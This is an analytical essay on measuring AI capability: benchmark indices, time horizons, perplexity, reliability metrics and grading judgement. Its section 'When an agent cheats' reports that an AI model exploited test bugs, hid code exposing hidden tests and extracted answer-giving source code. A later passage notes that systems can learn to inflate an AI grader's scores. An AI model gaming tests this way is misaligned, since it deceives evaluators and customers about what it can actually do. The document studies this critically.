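Old and New have no benchmark in common. Only differences between ability and difficulty affect the scores, so we can set the difficulty of Easy to 0. Old scored 73% on Easy, so its ability is 1. It scored 27% on Medium, so Medium's difficulty is one unit above Old's ability, at 2. Middle scored 88% on Medium, so its ability is 4, and it scored 50% on Hard, so Hard's difficulty is also 4. New scored 73% on Hard, so its ability is 5, four units above Old. The formula also predicts the missing scores. Old would score about 5% on Hard, for example, and New about 99% on Easy.

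Here five scores determine five unknowns, so the fit is perfect and can't test whether a single scale describes the models well. Real data contain many more scores than unknowns, and no set of abilities and difficulties reproduces them all. A program therefore searches for the values that come closest, and the remaining errors indicate how well the single scale works.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

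In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's index that gives each model a single score. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part. Item response theory usually deals with single questions, but Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as one item and the percentage score as the result. They estimated about 250 abilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer so that the remaining models would link the benchmarks more firmly.

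Ho and colleagues fixed the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These numbers mean little by themselves, so they suggest comparing gaps with one that people know from experience. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, for instance, is 1.05 units, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them.

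The published index uses a different zero and unit, which put GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI gives scores of 136.6 for o1-mini (September 2024), 142.7 for o1 (December 2024) and 147.1 for o3 (April 2025). Its page on GPT-6 Astra gave that model 167 in September 2026. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were o1-mini and o1-preview. Since then, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year. For non-reasoning models, the figure is 6 points a year.

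Small differences between models' scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5 and overlaps with the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overlap alone doesn't settle which model is better, because an error in the estimated difficulty of a shared benchmark moves both scores together. By November 2026 Epoch AI had switched to a Bayesian version of the method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets users compare two models directly.

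Perfect scores cause a different problem because the formula never reaches 100% at any finite ability, so an analyst may have to replace them with slightly lower scores. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% is 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a score of 99.9% is 6.9 units above it, so the choice of replacement can matter a lot. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, raises this problem for the new version. Very hard benchmarks are also difficult to place on the scale. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the results are little help in estimating how much better a model must be to reach 50%. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high.

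A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Overall ability still predicts scores well, with an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The index is a reasonable summary of general progress, but coding results are more useful for choosing a coding tool.

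METR has its own index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues present alongside the time horizon in their November 2026 update. METR uses its own evaluations of public models to study abilities that could speed up AI research, while Epoch AI combines its own test results with scores from other sources to track progress across many fields.

### Converting between index points and hours

An index has no natural unit, so it is tempting to translate it into hours. Ho and colleagues took models for which METR had published a time horizon, fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The result is

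horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. For GPT-5 the formula gives 181 minutes, compared with 138 in METR's first suite. For Claude Opus 4 it gives 43 minutes, half of METR's 86. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has a longer horizon than the formula predicts, which makes sense if Claude models are particularly good at coding, since METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. The conversion can therefore be off by a factor of two even for models within the range of the data.

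The formula implies that the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, which would double the horizon about every four months. (Their main text gives around five months, but their own calculation in a footnote gives four.)

As a rule of thumb, a gain of about five points on the ECI corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Growth rates give a similar figure. If the index rises by 14 points a year and the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently on METR's chart, each doubling corresponds to 4.7 points. The four-month figure is for the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon doubles equally fast as long as the slope of METR's curve doesn't change. By the five-point rule, GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would mean an 80% horizon about ten times as long.

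This prediction is about the kind of task in METR's suite, and it becomes harder to check as the suite runs out of long tasks. Naam's objection that benchmark measures overstate what AI can do in real research work would still apply even if the conversion between two such measures were perfect.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) instead use AI models' results to infer how long tasks take humans. They applied item response theory to pass-or-fail results on individual tasks from METR's original suite, SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks. On METR's 170 tasks, for which they already had human times, the estimated difficulty for AI rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

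Liu and colleagues then used this line to estimate how long untimed tasks would take people. If a task is two units harder than one that takes an hour, the estimate is 2.26 × 2.26, or about five hours. They report that their estimates for SWE-bench Verified agree well with the rough time bands human annotators had given the tasks. They also took the best model from each two-month period and converted its ability into a 50% time horizon. This horizon doubled about every six months, close to the seven months in METR's first paper.

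This is only partly independent validation of METR's trend, although Liu and colleagues describe it as independent. Many of the tasks are new, but the hours still come from METR's human completion times, so any errors in those carry over. BRIDGE also assumes that tasks that are hard for AI take people a long time, which is not true in every field. Even for software, Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that are about equally hard for an AI could take people any amount of time in that range.

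### Whether equal steps are equal gains in ability

A rise of 14 index points a year sounds like steady progress, whereas a time horizon that doubles every four months sounds explosive. Yet both describe much the same models. Consider four imaginary models, released a year apart:

| Year | Index | 80% time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 15 minutes | 4% |
| 2 | 140 | 1 hour | 25% |
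| 3 | 150 | 4 hours | 75% |
| 4 | 160 | 16 hours | 96% |

In this example, the horizon doubles with every five index points, and the benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.22 per point. The index rises by 10 points every year, so progress looks steady. Measured in hours, progress accelerates, with gains of 45 minutes, 3 hours and 12 hours. Measured by benchmark score, it speeds up and then slows down. All three columns rank the models in the same order, and formulas convert each column into the others, so more test results that fit those formulas could not show which column has the right spacing.

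To tell whether ability itself is accelerating, we would need a scale on which equal distances are equal gains, just as a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as a rise from 20 to 30. Some critics argue that general capability has no such scale.

The spacing of an item response theory scale comes from the S-shaped curve that the analyst chose. The formula treats a step from 50% to 73% as equal to a step from 73% to 88%, on every benchmark. The data don't determine this choice. If we wrote ability as A = e^C and difficulty as B = e^D, the formula would become A^α / (A^α + B^α) and predict the same scores. But a model line that gained one unit of ability a year on the original scale would multiply its ability by about 2.7 every year on the new one. If we also let each benchmark have a curve of its own shape, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

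Measuring time horizons in hours, a natural unit, doesn't make them proportional to ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI research combined.

Benchmark designers look for problems that current models fail and the next ones might solve. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time. Adding these benchmarks to an index tilts it towards those strengths. Reasoning models could then score above the old trend even if they had improved much less at other work.

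This complicates the evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found strong evidence of it in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence if they all join older, easier tests to newer, harder ones. METR's suite does something similar, since its shortest tasks need a single step and its longer ones need many successful steps in a row. A change in what the tests measure could therefore change the slope of all three trends at about the same time.

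A scale can be useful even if its spacing is a convention. Ho and colleagues gave their statistical model no information about release dates, and the estimated ability of the best AI models still rose roughly in a straight line over time. If that trend continues, we can use it to predict when a model will reach a given benchmark score or time horizon. The predicted date stays the same if we stretch the scale and redraw the trend to match, so forecasts of observable results don't require a true unit of ability.

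A sudden change of pace is also harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale than a gentle curve is, because stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a curve but can't create a sharp bend. The bend must come from the models or from a change in the tests, and data from companies behind the frontier could help to distinguish the two. If the cause is the switch from easy to hard tests, those companies should speed up when they reach the same level, perhaps a year later. If the cause is a new training method, they should speed up when they adopt it, whatever their level.

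This reply is convincing for rankings and dates, but it doesn't justify treating an index's growth rate as the growth rate of ability. METR found that Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The same models could show a different ratio if their progress were measured in hours or raw scores instead of points on Anthropic's index.

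### Perplexity of base models

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure that needs no test questions. Perplexity measures how badly a base model predicts text. Companies train the base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, then train it further to make an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

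To calculate log-perplexity, one takes a text that was not in the training data and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better. If the probabilities for three tokens were 50%, 25% and 80%, the log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77. The perplexity would be e^0.77, or about 2.2, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

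OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on held-out data from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

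Pachocki thinks that lower perplexity leads to new abilities. He writes that when OpenAI upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they are better at monitoring AI behaviour. But he matched abilities to perplexity levels after the fact, and he acknowledges that the levels at which they would appear were not obvious beforehand. A low value may therefore be a reason to test for new abilities, but it doesn't show which abilities a model has.

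Perplexity also doesn't measure what developers add after training the base model. Pachocki concedes, in a list of limitations that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that reasoning in writing makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart. Over roughly the same period, however, the longest time horizon on METR's chart rose from a few minutes to about five hours.

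Comparisons between companies are difficult because the average is per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models make the same total error of 20 on a passage. If one splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, even though they predict the text equally well. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's evaluation data. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggests bits per byte, which divides the total error by the text's length in bytes, so the result doesn't depend on how a model splits the text.

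The same issue could affect OpenAI's own trend, since GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI describes the held-out data set as small.

Equal drops in log-perplexity also don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. No model can reach zero, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. If this floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the same fall removes only a fifth. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, while each small improvement corresponds to a larger gain in intelligence.

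## Reliability and the choice of success rate

METR's headline figure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised may need it to succeed 99% of the time. The company also needs to know how reliable the agent is, meaning how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts and small changes in conditions. Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability.

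### Repeated attempts at the same task

Suppose Agent A always solves half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both score 50% on average, but two other measures distinguish them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

| Attempts (k) | A: at least one success | A: all succeed | B: at least one success | B: all succeed |
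|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

B is the better agent for finding a proof that a computer can verify, because one success in eight attempts is enough. A is better if every answer goes straight to a customer, provided someone knows which tasks to give it.

Evaluators usually estimate both measures from a larger number of attempts. For an agent that succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives

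pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. Eight attempts, for example, form 28 pairs. If six of the eight succeed, 15 pairs contain two successes and one pair contains two failures, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. The formulas assume that an attempt leaves nothing behind that affects later ones.

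Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded there on 61% of single attempts but on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only 2% of the time. Pass^k is higher than the single-attempt rate raised to the power k whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends the gap between the two as a quick test for such hidden differences.

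Real agents fall between A and B. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría which found that METR's horizons become 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average if an agent has to succeed in four runs out of four. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for an agent, the horizons would become at least five times shorter on a typical METR curve.

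### The horizon at 80%

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so a higher required success rate means a shorter horizon. Rearranging METR's logistic curve gives the horizon at any success rate q:

t = h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is 1/4 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 1/9 and the 99% horizon is 1/99. A flatter curve makes all of these fractions smaller.

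The later version of METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap has since been wider for some leading models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
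| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |

METR tested the first three models on its first suite and Claude Opus 4.6 on the larger one. The estimates for Opus 4.6 date from February 2026, before METR corrected the mistake that had made its curves too flat. The correction lowered that model's 50% horizon to about 12 hours and probably also narrowed the gap between the two horizons.

Claude Opus 4.5 more than doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, lists an 80% horizon of 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the 80% horizon had grown little across four leading models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concludes that Opus 4.5 is mainly strong on longer tasks. This may be right, but the low 80% horizon could also be a side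 effect of METR's two-parameter curve, because extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve.

Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty is roughly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which is another reason for caution. If an agent's success rate is close to 80% in this range, a slight change in ability can move its 80% horizon across most of the range. The 80% horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all fall in the upper part of this range.

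An 80% horizon can refer to a random task of a given length or to one of typical difficulty for its length. Some 30-minute tasks are much harder for an AI than others, and averaging over them gives a flatter curve of success rate against task length than the curve for typical tasks. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss found that the choice between the two curves changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The curve for random tasks is the relevant one for a manager who knows only how long a task would take a person.

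### A 99% horizon of seven seconds

Claude Opus 4.5's horizons of 289 and 27 minutes imply a steepness β of about 0.58. With the unrounded value, its 99% horizon would be 289 × (1/99)^1.71 minutes, or about seven seconds. The model can complete some tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person a few seconds.

This figure is an extrapolation and is very sensitive to the 80% horizon. If that horizon were 54 minutes instead of 27, the same calculation would put the 99% horizon at 67 seconds, ten times as long. Errors of a factor of two are normal for METR's estimates. The result also depends on the logistic curve having the right shape far from the region where it fits the data best.

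A more basic problem is that faulty tasks can prevent valid estimates at high success rates. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's first paper, points out that if errors in the tasks limited every model to a 98% success rate, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. He writes that a valid estimate would need a suite in which far fewer than 1% of the tasks are faulty or unfair. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro found much higher rates.

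Kwa also estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has only a 4% chance of passing 30 tasks in a row, so 30 straight passes are good evidence that its rate is above 90%. Equally good evidence for a rate above 99% requires about 300 straight passes. METR's suite of January 2026 had 228 tasks across all lengths. Running each task more often would not make up for the shortage, since an agent tends to repeat its result on a given task. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could easily miss the rare kind that the agent would fail in actual use.

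### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord proposed a simpler way to get from the 50% horizon to higher success rates. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the agent runs a constant risk of failing for every minute that the task would take a person. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, this risk is called the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives

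p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

so the 50% horizon h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The horizon at a success rate q is h × ln(q) / ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, and the 99% horizon about 1/69. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

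One would expect a constant hazard if a task were a long chain of steps, each with a small chance of failure, and the agent could not recover from mistakes. Ord found that the resulting curve fits METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, even though it has one parameter instead of two. The constant-hazard curve predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 0.25, and the difference is within the margin of error. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* also found similar horizons with the two curves, although it doesn't treat METR's logistic curve as an explanation of how a model's reasoning fails.

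Claude Opus 4.5 fits the model much less well:

| Success rate | Logistic curve through METR's two estimates | Half-life of 289 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 min | 289 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |

Human success rates don't fit a constant hazard either. People who attempted METR's tasks succeeded on about 50% of those an hour and a half long. With a constant hazard, this would fall to 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for 12 hours, which is the correct value for 6 hours.) One possible reason is that people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another is that METR pooled people of different skill, and the most skilled account for most of the successes on long tasks.

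Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant hazard with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, and humans had 0.37. These results persuaded Ord to withdraw the assumption. Ord adds in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the Weibull curve predicts a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

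Zhao argues that the withdrawal went too far, because a declining hazard across a set of tasks is weak evidence about the hazard within each task. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 58% at one hour would give only 12% at four hours. The hazard therefore appears to decline, even though it is constant within every task, because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

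Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry as much risk as one attempt at a two-hour task with the same hazard. The horizon for succeeding in two out of two attempts should then be half the ordinary horizon, and for four out of four it should be a quarter. If the hazard declines during a task, the second hour of a long task is safer than a fresh start, so the horizons for repeated success should be shorter than these fractions, whereas a rising hazard should make them longer. Merlet Echavarría reports a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 where a constant hazard predicts 4, which suggests that the hazard rises.

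Zhao's own analysis of METR's runs found no clear evidence of a declining hazard in any model. For all five leading models in METR's first data release, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard, even when he compared only runs started at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the second release, he could make the same comparison for five leading models, and it pointed to a rising hazard in three. But when he used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The analysis also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. A rising hazard could mean that errors accumulate as an agent works, or that tasks become harder for an agent faster than they become longer for a person. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task at several lengths to distinguish the two.

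The half-life model is therefore best used as a rough rule for the average success rate near the 50% horizon. Neither it nor the alternative models are reliable at 99%, where estimates of a single AI system's horizon range from seconds to minutes.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and severity

A success rate of 99% would still leave out how an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

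- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools.
- Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it is right.
- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often the agent breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

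They designed 12 metrics that don't reward accuracy as such. For example, consistency of outcome is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. It is 1 for Agent A and 0 for Agent B. An agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1, so the metric is only useful alongside the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench. Each model did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also ran tests with five rewordings of each instruction, with simulated faults at a rate of 20%, and with changed formats for data and tools. The models rated their own confidence after each task, and a language model judged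 whether they had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Agents took similar kinds of actions from run to run but in different orders. Most models handled faulty tools well, yet many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.

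Other aspects of reliability improved more. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. A user who wants to check only the doubtful answers needs the agent to identify them. The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation and severe violations were rare. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

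Consistency seems higher in Nguyen and Fithian's results on METR's tasks, where repeated attempts all agreed in 83% of cases. This may be because the suite ranges from trivial tasks to ones that take people more than a day. Agents tend to succeed every time on tasks far below their level and fail every time on tasks far above it. They are probably less consistent on tasks they can only just do.

Two benchmarks with one harness each are also a narrow basis for a claim about reliability in general. Errors in the tests also distort the results. Earlier work had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so only the other 26 were kept. Restricting the test to sound tasks clearly improved predictability scores, because a faulty answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions for agents that act on the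 outside world or keep a memory: whether they can recover from failures and whether people can keep them under control.

### When an agent cheats

All these measures assume that someone can tell a success from a failure. METR (2026) had trouble doing so in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

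The 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts attempts in which the model cheats as failures. This puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting these attempts as failures is right for a customer, who asked for a working program and did not get one. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly.

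Counting cheating as success measures the ability to satisfy a scoring program by any means, which is a real ability but not the one METR wanted to measure. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. It also thinks that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats. Its standard estimate depends on catching the cheating, because any cheating runs that software and human reviewers miss count as successes and make the horizon too long.

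### Why METR uses 50%

The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried in May 2026 that Claude Mythos had "broken" METR's chart by solving nearly everything in the suite. Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. If METR required 80% success, the existing tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement, and at 95% even more. He considers reliability the key problem with generative AI, and thinks a chart with a 50% threshold doesn't address it at all.

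He is right about what the chart leaves out, but horizons at higher success rates are harder to measure. Near the 50% horizon, an agent produces many successes and many failures, which together determine where the curve crosses 50%. At a 99% success rate, 100 attempts yield about one failure, and a single faulty task can cause it. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. The headroom at 95% would be useful only if METR could measure the 95% horizon.

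A 50% success rate can also be useful when someone checks the work. Suppose a task takes a person four hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 30 minutes. If the attempt fails half the time and the person then starts from scratch, the average time is 30 minutes plus half of four hours, or two and a half hours. At this success rate, the agent saves time as long as checking takes less than half as long as doing the task. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because people review their output, whereas an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be unacceptable if nobody reviews its work.

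The best argument for the 50% bar is that the trend may be the same as with a stricter one. In METR's first paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If the ratio between them stays constant, a stricter bar delays every milestone by a fixed time without changing the rate of progress. METR expects the same at higher success rates, though it hasn't measured them. The widening gap for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is a reason to doubt that the ratio is constant, even if the old fitting mistake explains part of that gap. Naam also reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

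## Judgement where answers cannot be checked quickly

METR's suites, like most of the tests described so far, consist of verifiable tasks, whose results a person or a program can check quickly and easily. Much professional work can't be checked this way. A research manager who has to pick one of three projects for the next six months may not learn whether she chose well until the six months are over, and even then she won't know how the other two would have gone. Judgement is the ability to choose well without clear, fast feedback on whether the choice was right.

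Three other things are easy to confuse with it. The manager relies on knowledge when she remembers that another team tried the first project and failed. She reasons towards a checkable answer when she works out how much computing time the second would need. She needs judgement to decide whether the other team had a bad idea or just carried it out badly, and whether the second project is worth its cost. She may also simply find the third project more fun, which is a matter of taste. A preference can't be mistaken, but a judgement can, even if nobody ever finds out. (AI researchers often use "research taste" for the ability to pick promising experiments. That is judgement in the sense used here, since some picks really do lead to better results than others.)

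### No answer key, and experts who disagree

Judgement is hard to measure partly because there is no answer key. Whoever grades a research plan has to use judgement too, and a grader with worse judgement than the system under test will mark some good plans as bad.

The other difficulty is that experts disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

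Agreement on three quarters of the papers may sound respectable, but two committees that drew lots would also agree fairly often. Suppose each accepts 25 papers out of 100. By chance alone, both would accept about 6% of the papers and both would reject about 56%, so they would agree on 62.5%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

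The committees' agreement, corrected for chance, was (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.33. On this scale, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Such disagreement also limits the score an AI system can reach. If the experts' ratings contain noise, even a perfect judge would not reproduce them exactly. A system that matches one expert about as well as a second expert does may have nothing left to gain on the test, even if its score is far below 100%.

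### Ways of grading judgement

The most direct approach is to have several experts rate each answer with a written rubric and to report how well they agree. High agreement shows that the ratings are repeatable but not that they are right, because experts who trained together or read the same authors can make the same mistake.

Pairwise comparison is easier for graders, who only have to say which of two answers is better. It also avoids the problem of some graders being stricter than others. Analysts often turn the choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the S-shaped curve of item response theory to the difference between two systems' ratings. A system rated one unit higher wins 73% of the time. But the ratings are purely relative, so one of two research plans wins even if both are useless. Graders in a hurry may also prefer the longer or more confident answer.

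Predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. A laboratory could ask a model which of two experiments will work better, run both and grade the forecast with a proper scoring rule. But luck plays a large part in each result, so it takes about 200 resolved questions to tell a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who flips a coin. Few organisations make 200 major strategic decisions in a decade. Old questions give faster results, but the model may have read the outcomes during training. For most big decisions, nobody tries the alternative, so there is no second result to compare with the first.

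AI graders are the cheapest option. Researchers show a model some examples that people have rated, have it rate others, and check its ratings against human ones. A good match on those examples doesn't guarantee a good match on new kinds of answers, and the grader may miss the same errors the system it grades makes. The grader becomes even less trustworthy if developers train a system to score well with it, since the system can learn to raise its scores without giving better answers.

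### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

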